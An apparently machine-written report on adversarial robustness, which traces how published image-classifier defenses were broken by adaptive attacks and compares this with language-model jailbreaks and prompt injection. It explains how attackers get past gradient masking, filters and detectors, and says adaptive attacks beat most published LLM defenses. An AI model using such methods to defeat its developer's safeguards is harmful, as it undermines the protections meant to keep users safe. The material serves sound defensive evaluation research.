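# What a decade of broken vision defenses predicts for language model jailbreak robustness

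## Background: adversarial examples, jailbreaks and how defenses are tested

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving acceptable outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "safe" or "malicious" for a file. The same problem now arises in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse requests such as help with building a weapon, but some users get that help anyway. Image classifiers have been studied for longer, and most published defenses for them failed once someone designed an attack for the specific defense. Forecasting whether language models will follow the same course requires some vocabulary from both fields.

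### A small change to a picture

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations. Training on labeled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in these calculations, called weights. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that such networks labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried. In one set of photographs, the network labeled every altered version "ostrich", although the typical change to a pixel was less than two steps on the 255-step scale for digital images.

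They named these inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from much the same definition, and gives the example of a panda picture that looks unchanged to the human eye but that a network no longer recognizes.

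Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The adversarial images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different images, at rates from 2% to 87% across pairs of digit classifiers.

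Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) developed a similar attack in computer security in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. They stated their assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to alter the input, because changing these assumptions changes the problem. For example, someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any. A threat model is a statement of this kind, covering what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and compute with them, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. A black-box attacker can still train a stand-in model, attack that, and hope that the same attack works on the target.

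Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes to an image can affect a classifier so much. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, the total rises by ε × n × m, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so moving each by 3% of its range shifts the total by more than ninety average weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about two. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. Their single-step attack raised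 one digit classifier's error rate to 89.4%.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label high confidence and large when it does not. An attacker turns this around and looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, f for the network and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is then

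$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where L is the loss and the condition under "max" means that no pixel value may move by more than ε. The usual limit is ε = 8/255. Each pixel has three color values running from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. The attacker may therefore move every color value in the picture, all at the same time, but none by more than eight steps.

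The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, showing how the loss would respond if that value rose slightly. Starting from a random permitted change, the attacker computes the gradient, nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, and trims back any value that has strayed past the limit. Then the attacker repeats the whole thing, perhaps 20 times:

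$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^{t}),\, y))\big)$$

Here α is the size of each nudge, "sign" keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, and "proj" does the trimming. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients would seldom do much better. They did not prove this, and the networks they tested were not designed to hide their gradients.

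### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training process. For each batch of pictures, the developer first attacks the network as it currently stands and then adjusts the weights to label the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

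The inner maximum is the attack described earlier. The outer minimum is a search for weights θ that keep the average loss low when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. If a developer could solve this exactly and the remaining loss were close to zero, no attack within the limit would work. In practice, developers can only approximate both halves, and even that takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each update in a common ten-step version takes nine times as much computation as an update in ordinary training.

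The quality of the inner attack mattered a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained against their one-step attack and cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the permitted changes were large, networks trained this way adapted to one narrow family of altered pictures and had no resistance to the repeated version of the attack.

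Robust accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried, so a model's score can only fall as attacks improve. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten categories. It correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. A researcher who had stopped at the one-step attack would have unknowingly overstated robust accuracy by ten points.

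A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, but the proof doesn't cover changes outside that limit. A small per-pixel limit is artificial, since a real attacker might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still considered it useful to test within such limits, arguing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

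### Jailbreaks beside adversarial images

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Attackers and defenders compete much as they do over images, but jailbreaks differ in every respect that made the image problem easy to measure.

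| | Adversarial image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel value, each by at most ε | Any text, over any number of turns |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Help the developer meant the model to refuse |
| Who judges it | Nobody needs to: the correct label is on file | Usually another language model, sometimes a human expert |
| What access the attacker has | In research, usually white-box | Often black-box, to a product that its maker can change at any time |

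Jailbreaks have no limit on how much the input can change because language models and image classifiers are meant to do different things. If someone turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so image researchers had to require that an attack leave the picture nearly the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no equivalent requirement. The developer wants the model never to produce certain content, whatever the input, so an attacker can use any input.

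Jailbreak success is also harder to judge. Studies usually report an attack success rate, which may mean the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works, and these can differ greatly. A language model often does the grading. Rando and colleagues note that many such graders count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless, which makes attacks look stronger than they are. Grading can also make a defense look stronger than it is. If the defense's output filter resembles the grader, both can miss the same harmful answers, and the defense can score almost perfectly. Success rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

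Finding the worst case is also harder for language models. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can follow a gradient, but text is made of discrete tokens, and changing one word can have unpredictable effects. According to Rando and colleagues, the strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts rather than optimization. Defenders have no automated attack for language models that is as reliable as projected gradient descent is for images. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the defense is strong, or that the attackers were unskilled or short of time.

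Attackers' access to a model varies more than the white-box and black-box labels suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels: attackers who see only the finished text, those who also see the probabilities behind it, and those who have the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and retrain it, which goes further than any attacker in the image literature. Retraining an image classifier would be pointless as an attack, because it would only make the attacker's own copy worse.

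### Prompt injections

A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues distinguish prompt injections from jailbreaks by whose intentions the attacker is trying to defeat. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. A user who only asks for a summary of the day's messages can end up with deleted files or leaked private data.

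People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the main user and "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that arrive through outside material. This report uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind. NIST (2025) attributes much of the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which leaves them no reliable way to tell the two apart. A prompt injection's success is often easier to establish than a jailbreak's, because testers can check whether the model took an unauthorized action, such as sending an email.

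### The safeguards

Developers have several ways of preventing jailbreaks:

- Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, through example answers and human ratings, so that it declines harmful requests.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of whatever the user writes.
- Input and output filters are separate classifiers that screen requests and answers and can block either.
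- Monitors look for signs of misuse over longer stretches of activity, so that the company can step in.
- Account checks establish who a customer is and allow the company to restrict or ban people who misuse the service.

Layered safeguards combine refusal training with filters, monitors and account checks, so an attacker has to get past all of them. Most of these layers run outside the model, on the company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusal training, which further training can remove.

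### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Security engineers judge a system by the strongest attacker it might face, and they assume that this attacker knows how the system works. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Designs leak, and a defense that relies on a secret design can fail all at once. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some things secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, provided that the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a credible threat model to assume, at minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries.

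Average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker needs only one failure and does not pick inputs at random.

A static evaluation tests a defense against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems. The result can mislead because the developer may have trained the defense on those attacks or similar ones. Even if the developer has not, the test only measures how the defense handles attacks that were not designed for it. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defense, using knowledge of that defense. Carlini and colleagues regard passing a static test as necessary but very far from sufficient.

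Gradient masking can make a defense look much more robust than it is. Some image defenses flatten or scramble the gradient that an attacker follows, often without their designers intending it. Projected gradient descent then fails to find the model's errors, so measured robust accuracy is high even though the errors remain. An attacker who recognizes the masking can still find them by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs or by choosing a different loss.

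Language model research has repeated the mistake. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

They also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they considered a defense insecure if a day's work on a GPU cluster could break it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is just as strict, and does not count it as an increase in robustness if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This standard is the right one for deciding whether a defense has removed a weakness. A company deciding whether to release a product also has reason to consider how much effort an attack takes, because a safeguard that makes it take a month instead of an afternoon may stop most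 of the people who would misuse the model. A language model can improve a good deal by the company's standard while barely improving by the stricter one, and much of the disagreement about progress comes from confusing the two.

### What a plateau would be

The forecasting question is whether language models' resistance to jailbreaks will keep improving or level off, as robust accuracy on images did. A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters treat as similar to the current one. Image defenses are the obvious candidate here, but the differences in the table above are reasons to doubt that the match is close.

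A plateau is a lasting slowdown in yearly gains while a large gap to the goal remains. A single flat year does not count, nor does a measure that stops rising because it is near its ceiling, nor does steady progress from a very low level. For images, the gap is the difference between accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack. The best classifiers label nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the best model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 reached 74% under attack. Jailbreaks have no such scale, so researchers have to infer whether progress has stalled from how often skilled attackers succeed, and how much time and money they need, from one generation of models to the next.

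## Re-evaluations of published vision defenses

Much of the evidence that vision defenses fail comes from a few papers in which researchers designed attacks against defenses that others had published. The share that failed is useful for a forecast about language models. So are the reasons defenders had believed their own results, because anyone who tests a language model can make the same mistakes.

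### Defensive distillation

The last step of a classifier turns its raw scores, one per category, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the raw score for category i, and T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this setting into a defense. They trained one network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training picture, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. They then trained a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities at the same high temperature, and used it at a temperature of 1. They expected the softer labels to produce a network whose answers would change little when the picture changed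 little.

Papernot and colleagues reported that the defense reduced an existing attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also reported that it shrank the gradients attackers follow by a factor of 10^30.

Those tiny gradients accounted for nearly all of the protection. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its raw scores about 100 times larger, to compensate for the division by T. At a temperature of 1, that division no longer shrinks them. Suppose an ordinary network's raw score for the correct category is 5 higher than for its only rival. The rival then gets a probability of about 0.7%. If the lead grows to 500, the rival's probability is about 10^-217, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers stores as zero. It also stores the gradient as zero, so the attacker can't use the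 gradient to choose how to change the input. But multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it doesn't correct any of the network's wrong answers.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid the effect by dividing the raw scores by T before computing the gradient. This and two other minor changes raised the attack's success rate on digits from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 4.7% of the pixels altered on average. The attack did worse against an undefended network, at 86%, but they had tuned it for distilled networks.

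That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped an older attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method from Goodfellow and colleagues. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this attack fails on distilled networks, but they could not explain why it still failed after they rescaled the scores. Their three new attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

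They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the older attack succeeded less often, as the defense's inventors had found. But the size of the smallest change the new attack needed was almost unrelated to the temperature (a correlation of −0.05), so raising the temperature had weakened the old attack without making the network harder to fool.

### Ten detectors

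Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was so difficult, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-evaluated the ten detectors in the first seven papers to propose this. They chose the papers because they were the earliest, not because they were easy targets.

Three of the detectors used a second neural network, or an extra output category, trained to recognize attacks. Three used principal component analysis, which breaks pictures down into common patterns of variation, on the theory that adversarial changes show up in the rarest patterns. Two compared the statistics of natural and adversarial images. One ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off to see whether its answer was stable, and one blurred the picture.

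Carlini and Wagner first attacked the underlying classifiers as an attacker unaware of the detectors would. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their inventors believed, often because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

Next they gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. For the detectors built from neural networks, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh category and used their usual method to search for an image that the combined system would put in one of the other wrong categories. One of these detectors had caught 98.5% of the attacks on digits that were made without knowledge of it. The informed attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those that fooled the unprotected network. Of the ten detectors,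 five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data such as digits.

One of the failures came from a quirk of the MNIST data. Adversarial digits stood out in the rarest patterns only because the border of an MNIST picture is nearly always blank and the attack had put faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border.

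The detector that randomly switched off parts of the network was the hardest to beat. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They traced this to a badly behaved loss function, replaced it with one averaged over many random versions of the network, and reached 98% success. A defender who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that an adaptive attack mostly failed. But the improved attack needed changes five times as large on CIFAR-10, though they were still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner did not consider this detector completely broken. They called randomness the most promising direction for future work.

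### Gradient masking in a three-pixel picture

Distillation hid the gradient by accident, while other defenses hide it by adding a step with no useful gradient. A small example shows how this works and how to get around it.

In a simple example, a linear classifier with weights w = (1, −2, 1) labels a picture with three pixel values, x = (0.67, 0.43, 0.27). The label is "dog" if the weighted sum is negative and "cat" otherwise. Hoping to remove small changes, the defender adds a step g before the classifier that rounds each value to the nearest tenth. The classifier then receives (0.7, 0.4, 0.3), and the sum is 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.2, so it correctly labels the picture "cat".

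An attacker who may move each value by at most 0.03 wants to push the total below zero. The gradient of the total is each weight multiplied by the slope of the rounding step. But rounding is flat almost everywhere. If 0.67 becomes 0.671, the result is still 0.7. The slope is therefore zero, and

$$\nabla_x\,\big(w\cdot g(x)\big) = (1\times 0,\; -2\times 0,\; 1\times 0) = (0, 0, 0)$$

Projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, so it stays at its starting point whether it runs for 20 steps or 20,000. A careless tester would conclude that the image is safe from attack.

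Rounding changes each value only slightly, so the attacker can pretend, for the gradient alone, that g leaves the picture as it was. This smooth stand-in has a slope of 1, and the gradient becomes w itself, (1, −2, 1). To lower the total, the attacker lowers the first and third values and raises the second:

$$x' = (0.64,\; 0.46,\; 0.24), \qquad g(x') = (0.6,\; 0.5,\; 0.2), \qquad w\cdot g(x') = 0.6 - 1.0 + 0.2 = -0.2$$

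The classifier now outputs "dog" with the rounding step still in place. Rounding helped the attacker in this case because it turned each change of 0.03 into a change of 0.1.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as "backward pass differentiable approximation". The attacker always runs the real defense to get its output, and uses the stand-in only to choose which direction to change the input. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both purposes, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and useless against another.

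Randomness and excessive depth can also hide a gradient. If a defense alters the picture randomly, the gradient can differ greatly between runs, so the attacker averages it over many runs. If a defense repeats a calculation many times in sequence, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large as the attacker computes it back through the steps. The attacker can then replace the calculation with an approximation or rewrite the problem in other variables.

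### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on all nine defenses with unproven claims of white-box robustness that were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They kept to the limits on the attacker stated in each defense's paper. Seven of the nine defenses masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The table gives the clearest comparisons, including one defense both with and without adversarial training.

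| Defense | How it works | Accuracy claimed under attack | What the new attack did | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | Used a smooth stand-in for the encoding | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | As above | 80% | As above | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the picture | Over 60% | Used stand-ins and averaged over random choices | 0% |
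| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | Averaged gradients over many sizes and positions | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Uses an image-generating model to clean up the picture | 46% | Used a stand-in for the cleaning step | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing described an attack that averages over many sizes and positions as computationally "impossible". Another defense, which switches off parts of the network at random, had been tested only against a one-step attack. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to zero. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which redraws handwritten digits with a generative model before classifying them. That attack succeeded 45% of the time.

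Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. At the same perturbation limit, adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy under attack, compared with 30% for the combination. The developers had trained the combined network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the training did not make it resistant to strong attacks.

### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

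Defenders responded to these results by trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defenses whose inventors tried such an attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and got past all thirteen. They picked the defenses before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not select for failures. They sent their findings to the inventors, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which never replied.

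"Nearly all" may be generous, since Tramèr and colleagues describe at least three of their own thirteen as having no explicit adaptive test. Still, most of these defenders had tried. Four cases show what their attempts missed:

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy claimed under attack | What the new attack did | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so outputs jump abruptly | 50.0% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points | 0.16% |
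| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each learn a different two-way split of the categories | 57% | Removed a calculation that made the gradient unstable | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | Ran longer, restarted, and added a different kind of attack | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with random others and averages the answers | About 57% | Computed the gradient through the blending step | 43.9% |

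The figure for Mixup inference looks respectable until one compares it with the same network without the defense, which scored 42.5%.

Ensemble diversity shows how ordinary the fixes could be. Its inventors had run several iterative attacks for only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated it with tools that already existed when they began. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 brought it to 20%, and 250 steps brought it to 10%. Attacking each picture three times lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining pictures lowered it to 0%.

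"The Odds are Odd" proposed a detector that adds random noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the classifier's scores shift too much. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, including some designed to survive the noise. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce pictures that are either barely misclassified, so that noise easily flips them back, or misclassified with abnormal confidence, and that both kinds stand out. They instead looked for a small change that would make the classifier's scores match those of a genuine picture from another category. The detector caught 17% of these pictures, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

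Tramèr and colleagues concluded that defenders had the tools they needed but used them badly. Many had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues also argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses.

### AutoAttack

A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how much an automatic test could still achieve. Its tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a model as robust on an image only if all four fail.

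Two of the four attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. The original uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defense look strong. The new versions start with large steps and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, they halve the step size and resume from the picture with the highest loss so far.

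The second of these versions also replaces the usual loss, which fails when a network is extremely confident, as distilled networks are. For a picture with correct category y, the replacement is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. The top of the fraction is the correct category's lead over its best rival, and the attack succeeds when that lead turns negative. Dividing by another difference between scores makes the overall scale irrelevant. If a defense multiplies every score by 100, the top and bottom both grow by 100 and the loss stays the same. On one CIFAR-10 network, the improved attack with the usual loss left 79.67% accuracy, while AutoAttack as a whole left 40.22%.

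The third attack searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another category. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so masking them can't stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 that did not use randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The exception differed by 0.03 percentage points, and its developers had tested it with an attack that needed much more computation. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, including eight that lost more than 30. All nine results for randomized defenses were also lower, seven of them by more than 10 points. For example, ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues studied, fell from 52.8% to 26.3% even with adversarial training.

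But the losses were uneven. Of the 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, 16 lost less than 6 points and nine lost between 11 and 40. Most of the first group used some form of adversarial training. The estimated failure rate of published defenses therefore depends heavily on whether the sample consists of new ideas or refinements to a method that already works. This sample may also make published defenses look more robust than they are, because several developers did not supply their models.

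Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it always finds the worst case. A version of k-Winners Take All kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it. Their claim that a person has to adapt the attack therefore still holds, but AutoAttack would have exposed most of the weak defenses with little effort.

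### A one-character change

About four years after AutoAttack, Carlini gave a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and played a recording of an attack on a recent defense. The defense, which he did not name, had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference.

The model correctly classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the attack supplied by the defense's developers, accuracy on a subset of images rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so something was wrong. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

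This is a single case that Carlini chose because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors still are. But it shows that a defense could pass expert review despite an obvious sign of trouble in its own results, years after researchers had published detailed advice on testing.

### Warning signs of a faulty test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five patterns in a defense's own results that suggest gradient masking. Each of them breaks a rule that a sound test must obey:

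- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can search much more thoroughly, so if it does worse, it is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Someone with full access could always ignore the extra information and use the black-box attack. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, pictures designed to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
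- An attack with no limit on changes fails to reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture with a picture of something else.
- A larger limit does not bring more success. Every change that a small limit allows, a larger limit allows too.
- Random guessing finds errors where a gradient attack finds none. In the three-pixel example, a random change within the limit flips the answer about one time in twenty, while a gradient attack that starts from the original picture never moves. Random changes rarely fool a classifier with thousands of pixel values, so a success there is even more suspicious.

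The results published for the error-correcting codes defense include a clear case of the third pattern, which its inventors missed. They reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by half of its full range, which is enough to turn any picture into the same flat gray square. With ten equally common categories, no classifier can label more than 10% of identical gray squares correctly, so the attack must have been failing. The inventors had cited the same results as evidence that their defense did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger changes.

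Later re-evaluations added signs of a weak evaluation that concern the choice of attacks. One is an adaptive attack that does no better than an attack that ignores the defense. Knowing about the defense should help, so this result suggests that the adaptation was poor. Tramèr and colleagues found this in the original evaluation of Mixup inference, where the adaptive attack averaged the results of several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradient at each step. Another sign is a long list of attacks that work in much the same way, as in the original evaluation of ensemble diversity, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

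The most basic fault is to rely on a static evaluation, as the original paper on defensive distillation did. Another paper, which proposed compressing pictures before classifying them, showed only that adversarial examples made for an undefended network stopped working after compression. It claimed more than 75% accuracy on digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. That was implausible from the start, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in the attack, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defense.

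These signs can reveal a bad evaluation, but an evaluation without them may still be bad. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear red flags in the original evaluation of the defense in "The Odds are Odd", partly because the paper reported so few results. They then reduced the defense's detection rate to zero.

### What survived

Adversarial training held up when the developer generated new, strong attacks during training. The 2018 study could not invalidate the claims Mądry and colleagues made for it. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with those of the defenses that failed. Several newer defenses presented as the best available were significantly less robust than this 2017 network. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models all used variations of adversarial training. The top CIFAR-10 model at the usual limit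 was trained with additional data and kept 59.53% accuracy.

Adversarial training still fails when the attack used in training is weak, as it was for thermometer encoding. k-Winners Take All was a more extreme case, because its masked gradients left adversarial training with almost no effect. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness when the attacker measures changes in another way. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of larger photographs, the adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested labeled 63.4% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 27.6% under attack, even though they halved the usual limit on the attacker's changes.

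Certified defenses survived because no attack within the stated limit can break a correct proof, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left two such defenses out of their 2018 study. A proof and a strong attack together can also closely bound a model's true robustness. For one digit classifier, a proof guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two.

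In 2020, certified defenses could not match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes much the same weakness. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by combining its answers on many noisy copies of a picture, typically guarantees safety only against changes even smaller than those people fail to notice, and it requires much more computation. Adversarial training still scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

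## Vision leaderboards: how fast robust accuracy rose and where it slowed

Adversarial training held up under stronger attacks, so progress on CIFAR-10 after 2018 came mostly from improving it. Scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, show how fast that progress was, when it slowed and what each gain required.

### How a model gets its score

RobustBench compares models on a fixed test. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10 images, the usual 8/255 limit on changes to them, and AutoAttack as the attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) reported results for more than 120 models across several rankings. They put more than 80 of the models in a public library, so anyone can download and attack them.

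They expected some developers to tune their defenses to AutoAttack and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Each entry therefore lists its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which decides the ranking and is lower if someone has found a better attack.

RobustBench excludes defenses that make random choices or run an optimization loop while classifying a picture, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of resources (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*). The top of the leaderboard therefore tracks the field's best method, so it measures progress more fairly than the average published defense does.

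A network with no defense ranks last on the list, labeling 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. Four published defenses score only slightly higher under attack, at 1.35% or less.

### The best score each year

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Network | Training pictures beyond the original 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra real pictures |
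| 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real pictures |
| 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real pictures |
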